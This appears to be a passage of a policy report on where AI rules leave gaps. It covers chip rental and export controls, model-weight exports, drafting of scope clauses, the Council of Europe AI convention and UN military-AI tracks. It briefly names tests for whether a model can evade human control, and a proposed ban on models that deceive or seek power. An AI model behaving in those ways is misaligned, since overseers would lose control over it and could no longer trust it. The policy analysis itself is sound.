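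The department has dealt with foreign subsidiaries more directly. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it receives them. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent can buy the chips, subject to other checks, and may then rent them to the Chinese firm. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data, trained a model on rented servers and planned to take the results home.

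In May 2025 the department partly closed this route by announcing that exporters and cloud companies may need a licence if they know that the chips will train a model for a Chinese party. They must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because the requirement depends on knowledge of a military purpose, it doesn't cover a commercial model, even if that model later reaches the Chinese army.

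The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote use of chips as it controls their shipment. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to have a way to confirm their location, which would help against smuggling but not against legal rental. Meanwhile, the department loosened its policy on shipments in January 2026, when it began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of normally refusing them.

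Controls on rental would be easier to enforce than controls on copied software. A cloud company knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can end the service, though it may not know who is behind a shell company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Such a reporting threshold would have the same problem as the state laws, because a customer could use fewer chips for longer or split a run among several providers. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations needs 25,000 chips for about five weeks, or 2,500 for a little under a year.

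The same point came up in the forum thread on Anthropic's disclosure, about international agreements that would verify AI development by monitoring large clusters. If strong models need less computing, more clusters are big enough to matter and a covert one is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need, which nobody outside the leading companies knows well.

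### Model weights and open release

A model's weights are a file, so a rule can treat sending them abroad as an export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on AI "diffusion" that would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

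The rule did not cover published weights. American export law generally does not apply to published information, and a ban on publishing would raise free speech objections, since an appeals court treated encryption source code as protected speech in 1999. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send weights privately to a laboratory in Dubai, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could get them. The rule also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

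This exclusion has a purpose that the one for chip rental lacks. Researchers and small companies rely on open models, and somebody has to decide to give the model away. But no later rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer that rents out a model on its own servers can still refuse a customer next year. The state laws and the EU Act address open release only through duties on the developer when it publishes. The EU Act also exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

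In June 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took the models off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available, Fortune reported. Because the government acted on named models, it did not have to wait for a general threshold. It also obtained changes to the product itself, which would benefit users at home, whereas a spyware licence protects only people abroad. But a developer cannot plan for a control that has no published criteria, and another administration could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

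#### China's draft

China proposed its own AI export controls in October 2026, covering 23 technologies that include models, software agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover companies that deploy a listed model overseas, but not foreign customers who access one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

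A foreign bank could therefore send questions to a listed model in Hangzhou without a licence, but its supplier would need one to install the model in the bank's own data centre. American chip controls similarly apply to the hardware and not to people who use it remotely.

The exclusion for rented chips leaves a larger gap than the Chinese exclusion for models used through a programming interface. Someone who rents a chip can train a model and keep it, so renting gives them almost everything that ownership would. Someone who uses a model through an interface gets only its answers, and the supplier can monitor and close the account. The Chinese exclusion is therefore easier to defend if the aim is to keep the technology in China, although customers can weaken that defense by using the answers to train a competing model. The defense is also weak if the aim is to prevent harm, because a foreign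 police force that wants to sort intercepted messages needs only the answers.

### Which uses the rules at the source reach

A safeguard that a developer adds before release, such as one that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen, covers every kind of user only if every customer gets the same model. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a separate version of Claude under looser terms, and the state laws would allow that as long as the developer described its approach honestly.

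The frontier laws also do not cover tools built for a single task. Face recognition software is not a general-purpose model, so these laws would not apply to it however much computing it used. The EU regulates it through the use-based parts of the AI Act. In most American states, the developer statutes add nothing to the law on police face searches.

A customer can also choose a model that falls outside the rules. An agency refused by a large developer could have its own engineers adapt an open model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the model's original developer had never trained anything larger, nobody involved would be a frontier developer. In New York and Illinois, the definition would exclude even an agency that trained a much larger model itself. The law would no longer depend on whether the agency called its work policing or national security, but the agency could still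 avoid it by using a smaller model or one it built itself.

Moving the boundary from the purpose of a use to the training of a model also means that the company, not the agency, holds the evidence. Outsiders then have to estimate how the company trained its model instead of proving the agency's purpose. From 2028, Illinois will give independent auditors access to the necessary records, but only at companies that already qualify as large frontier developers. A company that concludes from its own count that all its training runs fall below the threshold never has to hire an auditor to check.

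## Which drafting methods leave fewer gaps, and what do they cost?

When a law places duties on developers, its coverage depends on a model's training instead of its use, but an agency can still choose a model that the law doesn't cover. Every scope clause leaves somebody out, and one can find out whom by attaching different scope clauses to the same duty and checking the same customers against each.

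### One duty, six scope clauses

Suppose a parliament wants developers or users to test powerful AI models before anyone puts them to use. Testers would check whether a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, break into computer networks on its own or evade human control. A company in that country has trained such a model, and five customers want it:

- a bank, which would use it over the internet
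- the national police, who would use it the same way
- the army, which wants a copy of the weights on a classified network
- the intelligence agency, which wants a copy to retrain on its own data
- a foreign interior ministry, which wants a copy on its own servers

The parliament's lawyers could write the scope clause in six ways.

| Method | Wording |
|---|---|
| List of covered uses | "This Act applies to models in banking, health care, hiring and policing." |
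| General-purpose criterion | "Nobody may use or supply an untested model, except for closed research or defence against an attack under way, and then only on a scale that fits that purpose." |
| "All circumstances" clause | "Every user must have the model tested, in all circumstances, including armed conflict." |
| Change-of-use rule | "This Act does not apply to models for defence or national security. Whoever puts such a model to another use must have it tested first." |
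| Notice on crossing a boundary | "A body that wants an untested model for defence, national security or export must notify the regulator and agree how to test it. The supplier may not deliver until then." |
| Duty on the developer | "A company that trains a model must test it before using it or supplying it to anyone." |

The general-purpose criterion comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the change-of-use rule from the EU AI Act, notice with negotiation from nuclear safeguards, and the developer duty from American state laws on frontier models. Weapons treaties often use "all circumstances" wording, and lists are common everywhere.

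The results below assume that the law stops at the border unless the clause mentions supply or export.

| Method | Bank | Police | Army | Intelligence agency | Foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of covered uses | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| General-purpose criterion | Covered | Covered | Covered, except when under attack | Covered, except when under attack | Covered through the supplier |
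| "All circumstances" clause | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| Change-of-use rule | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Notice on crossing a boundary | Covered | Covered | Negotiates its terms | Negotiates its terms | Supplier must agree terms first |
| Duty on the developer | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes once it retrains its copy | Covered |

Companies would find the list easiest to follow, because a bank can read it and see whether the Act applies to banks. It also leaves the most accidental gaps. If nobody had thought to list shipping, a shipping company could use the model exactly as the bank does and not be covered until parliament amended the Act.

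Under the general-purpose criterion, the Act covers an unforeseen use unless the user can show that it fits a permitted purpose. Coverage then depends largely on the exceptions. An army that faces attempted intrusions every day could argue that an attack is always under way. The condition on scale limits that argument, since an inspector can count the staff with access more easily than prove the army's intent.

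The "all circumstances" clause applies unconditionally to the army and the intelligence agency, but it covers only what the law's definitions include. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", yet Russia could still present the gas in the Moscow theatre as lawful because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon leaves out chemicals for law enforcement. The clause also causes problems in an emergency, because a commander whose model needed an urgent repair would have to wait for a new test or break the law. Legislators would therefore probably add a waiver, as the Pentagon did in its directive on autonomous weapons.

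The change-of-use rule applies when the police borrow the army's copy. It requires a test at that point, but the test takes place on the day of the operation, on a version that no regulator has seen, and only if the police admit that they borrowed it. The notice rule addresses this by requiring the excluded customer to identify itself beforehand. However, it relies on a supplier who can withhold delivery. An agency that trains its own model has no supplier, so the regulator would depend on the agency's honesty.

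A duty on the developer covers the most customers for the least effort, because one test serves all five. The test checks what the model can do but not what the customer does with it. The foreign ministry would receive the same tested model as the bank, and could use it to sort dissidents for arrest.

Drafters can combine these methods. If the developer tests the original model, and any excluded body that retrains or builds a model must notify the regulator and agree on a further test, all five customers face some check. The remaining gap is a model that a state builds and doesn't declare. Better wording can make this illegal but can't reveal that it has happened.

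On paper, the broadest scope clauses leave the fewest gaps. But a parliament or treaty conference must adopt them, and the bodies they would cover can influence that decision.

### How the Council of Europe's AI convention shrank

Unlike most treaty negotiations, those for the Council of Europe's AI convention left a public record of how the scope clause changed, because the negotiators published several drafts. Stoyanova (2025) compared these drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 applied to AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors" and gave individuals specific rights, including a right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the words on private actors and most of the rights, and the final text did not restore them.

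Establishing who asked for what is harder. The Council of Europe keeps governments' positions secret, and its secretariat turned down Stoyanova's request for them in April 2025. Accounts of the bargaining therefore rest on leaks and interviews with participants, such as those Hoxtell conducted.

#### Companies

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's final treaty (2024) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A contractor that runs face recognition for the police is therefore covered. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Voluntary measures can be enough, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

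Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell attributes this mainly to the United States. An executive order bound mostly federal agencies, and Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, so American negotiators accepted binding rules only for the public sector. American technology trade groups, including SIIA, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to support binding duties on companies and warned against surrendering authority to an unelected European body. Company representatives said little in the talks, and far fewer attended after the July 2023 draft appeared, probably because it gave them what they wanted.

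#### National security

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security. Its officials reasoned that a government that abused human rights could then not join without accepting limits on its own security services, and they named China as an example. They also thought that states which respect rights should not make exceptions for themselves. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree. Those governments had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and would not accept its inclusion in a treaty, so the United States gave way.

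The final text has two exclusions. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to its national security interests, so a government may still choose to apply it to its intelligence service. Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether. The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

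According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention still covers other uses of a dual-use system, as well as ordinary policing. This works like the change-of-use rule. But the report says policing is covered only as long as national security interests are not at stake, and each government judges that for itself. The convention's test is also looser than the AI Act's. The Act exempts a system only if its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, while the convention lets a government leave out any activity "related to" its security interests.

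The treaty's security clause still requires security activities to be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions, so "blanket exemption", the label Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) gives it, fits the defence clause better. The condition adds little, though, because international law binds those governments anyway. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the treaty's principles and obligations "fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them.

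Critics favoured a different clause. ECNL (2023) pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights keeps national security within its scope and treats it as a possible reason for limiting a right. *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's opinion on the near-final text, proposed the same approach. It would have let a party "restrict" the treaty's application if an activity was necessary to protect its security or defence, and it would have removed the separate defence exclusion.

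The difference between the two clauses affects the duty to test. The draft that went to the Assembly, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers' *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), tells parties to require testing before first use "where appropriate". Under the clause as adopted, an intelligence service that skipped the test would not have to justify doing so under the treaty. The Assembly's clause would have kept the use within the treaty and required the government to show that skipping the test was necessary. The negotiators adopted neither of the Assembly's changes.

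#### Who joined

By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Five of those states are outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, at a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

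The United States pressed to leave companies out by default, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed it. All four signed after the negotiators agreed, but none has ratified, so the narrower text on companies has not yet created legal obligations for any of them. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The concession on national security did more for participation, because the only party that has ratified could not have agreed to the wider clause.

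That ratification adds little protection against security uses. The EU will carry out the treaty mainly through the AI Act, and both texts exclude national security, according to the recital that EU Monitor reproduces. Neither therefore covers an intelligence agency in the EU.

The narrowed treaty still requires governments to assess the effects of AI on human rights, a duty that Hoxtell credits to campaigners. Its clause on companies also allows a government to do more than it requires. Norway declared that it would apply the full principles to private actors, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. The drafters expected parties to go further as their own laws developed, but parties can change their declarations at any time, so a government could also reverse its choice.

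The case complicates the assumption that wider coverage always loses a treaty members. Covering companies would probably have lost the treaty American support, and covering security services would have lost it the EU's. The United States also saw an advantage in broad coverage, because as a condition of entry it would keep abusive governments from gaining respectability by signing. A drafter therefore has to know which members a treaty needs before deciding how much coverage to give up.

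### The UN's separate tracks

The UN limited its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI to non-military matters from the start. The panel has 40 scientists, and the General Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The UN discusses military AI separately from other uses of AI, and in more than one forum. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, mainly on matters other than autonomous weapons, which have been the subject of a separate expert group in Geneva since 2016. There are also initiatives outside the UN. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) counted at least seven international initiatives on governing military AI.

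Of the five customers for the tested model, the bank and the police fall under the scientists' mandate and the army under the military track. The intelligence agency is difficult to place because some countries run such agencies within the armed forces and others under civilian ministries, so the same work could count as military in one country and non-military in another.

The scientists can still study the model itself, because its ability to help with a pathogen doesn't depend on who is asking. But the split affects evidence about use. If an army found that the model failed under pressure in a way that also endangered hospitals, it might not report the failure, and any report would go through different channels.

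#### Proposals to join them

The most ambitious proposal comes from Viveros Álvarez, who served on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Its upper tier would ban mass surveillance, weapons without human oversight, and AI in the development or use of weapons of mass destruction. It would also ban models that deceive, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or improve themselves without human direction. Many of these bans concern what a model can do, so they would work like a duty on the developer and would not need to distinguish civilian from military users.

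CIGI's paper, whose co-author Tim Sweijs advises the commission's secretariat, starts from the military side and argues for a regime that covers the production, spread, deployment and battlefield use of military AI. Because civilian companies do much of the production, it would bind them too, even if it were written for armies.

Governments have been more cautious at the summits. They met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and also invited companies and academics. The resulting declarations are voluntary and cover only the military domain. According to CIGI, critics of the first declaration complained that it did not define "responsible AI".

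#### Objections

Some who think general law is enough object to any new military rules, joined or not, because negotiating them would dilute the discussion and draw effort away from applying that law. CIGI replies that new norms can spell out how the old rules apply to new systems without changing those rules. The Geneva expert group's attempt to do this for autonomous weapons supports CIGI's reply in principle, but it took nearly ten years, which bears out the concern about effort.

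Another objection is that including military AI in the civilian dialogue would delay agreement on everything else. Governments that want help with AI in schools and clinics have little reason to wait for the great powers to agree on targeting software. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a voluntary declaration that covered only military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Adding military AI to the civilian dialogue would therefore probably lose it members.

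Excluding military uses from the mandate did not win unanimous support, though. The Assembly appointed the 40 scientists in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States objected to the UN's role in AI, an objection that the narrow mandate did not address.

A looser connection would have fewer drawbacks than a merger. The scientists could send their findings on what models can do to the military forum, and delegates there could ask them technical questions, without either body gaining power over the other's subject. Both forums would then argue from the same facts, though armies would have no new duties.

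### Remedies outside the text

Even a carefully written scope clause will unintentionally leave out some uses. Three institutional remedies have been used in other fields.

#### An agency that looks for gaps

William Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts that regulators who share a problem will each wait for the others to act. One answer is to make a single body responsible for finding what they all miss. The United States tried this in finance after the insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because of financial contracts sold by a unit that no regulator had supervised effectively. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of the financial regulators. The council must by law identify gaps in regulation, and by a two-thirds vote it can place a company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve.

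In 2013 and 2014 the council placed four companies under that supervision: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold much of its business and won its release in 2016, so the supervision did reduce a risk. A court overturned the decision on MetLife the same year, and by 2018 the council had also released AIG and Prudential. The council found companies that lacked this supervision and assigned them to a regulator, but the companies contested its decisions and a new administration used its powers less.

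A similar council for AI would need the power to assign a use to a regulator. If it could only publish reports, each regulator could keep waiting for another to act. The council would also need staff with security clearances, or it would find gaps only in the rules for companies and police.

#### Reviewing exclusions on a fixed date

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention left "law enforcement" undefined for more than two decades, partly because nothing obliged them to return to it. An expiry date creates that obligation. Section 702, the American law on collecting foreigners' messages, lapses unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2018 Congress added a court-order requirement for a narrow class of FBI searches, and in 2024 it renewed the power for only two years. The deadlines forced a public debate and small changes each time, but Congress never let the power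 expire. A review date therefore gets a rule reconsidered but does little to change the outcome.

Under the Committee of Ministers' draft of the Council of Europe's convention, each party reports within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. It doesn't have to report on how it uses the national security clause, the treaty's largest exclusion. One more sentence could have required each government to state how often it had relied on that clause and for what kind of system.

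#### Equivalent rules for exempt bodies

An exempt body can also write its own rules, as the Pentagon did with its directive on autonomous weapons. President Biden's administration left national security systems out of its AI rules for other agencies, then issued a separate framework for those systems in October 2024. The framework banned some uses and required agencies to test high-impact systems and list them every year. A president can withdraw such a framework without Congress's approval.

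Separate rules for an excluded use can also fail when the people who apply them have competing duties. Civil aviation rules exclude military aircraft, so Britain's Ministry of Defence ran its own airworthiness system. The people who applied its rules also had to keep the aircraft flying. In September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the ministry and its contractors had produced a safety assessment full of errors because they assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. In 2010 the ministry created a separate Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying.

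An outside supervisor can be stronger, as long as legislators support it. Europol, the EU's police agency, has its own data protection rules, which the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to delete data on people whom it had not linked to a crime within six months. That June, EU legislators amended Europol's rules so that it could keep much of what it already held.

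A drafter could make the exclusion conditional. An army or intelligence service would stay outside the duty to test only while a body independent of it confirmed that the service's own rules required an equivalent test. If the confirmation lapsed, the general duty would apply. The Council of Europe's convention contains the beginnings of such a condition in its "understanding" that security activities respect international law, but it names nobody to check this and sets no consequence for violations.
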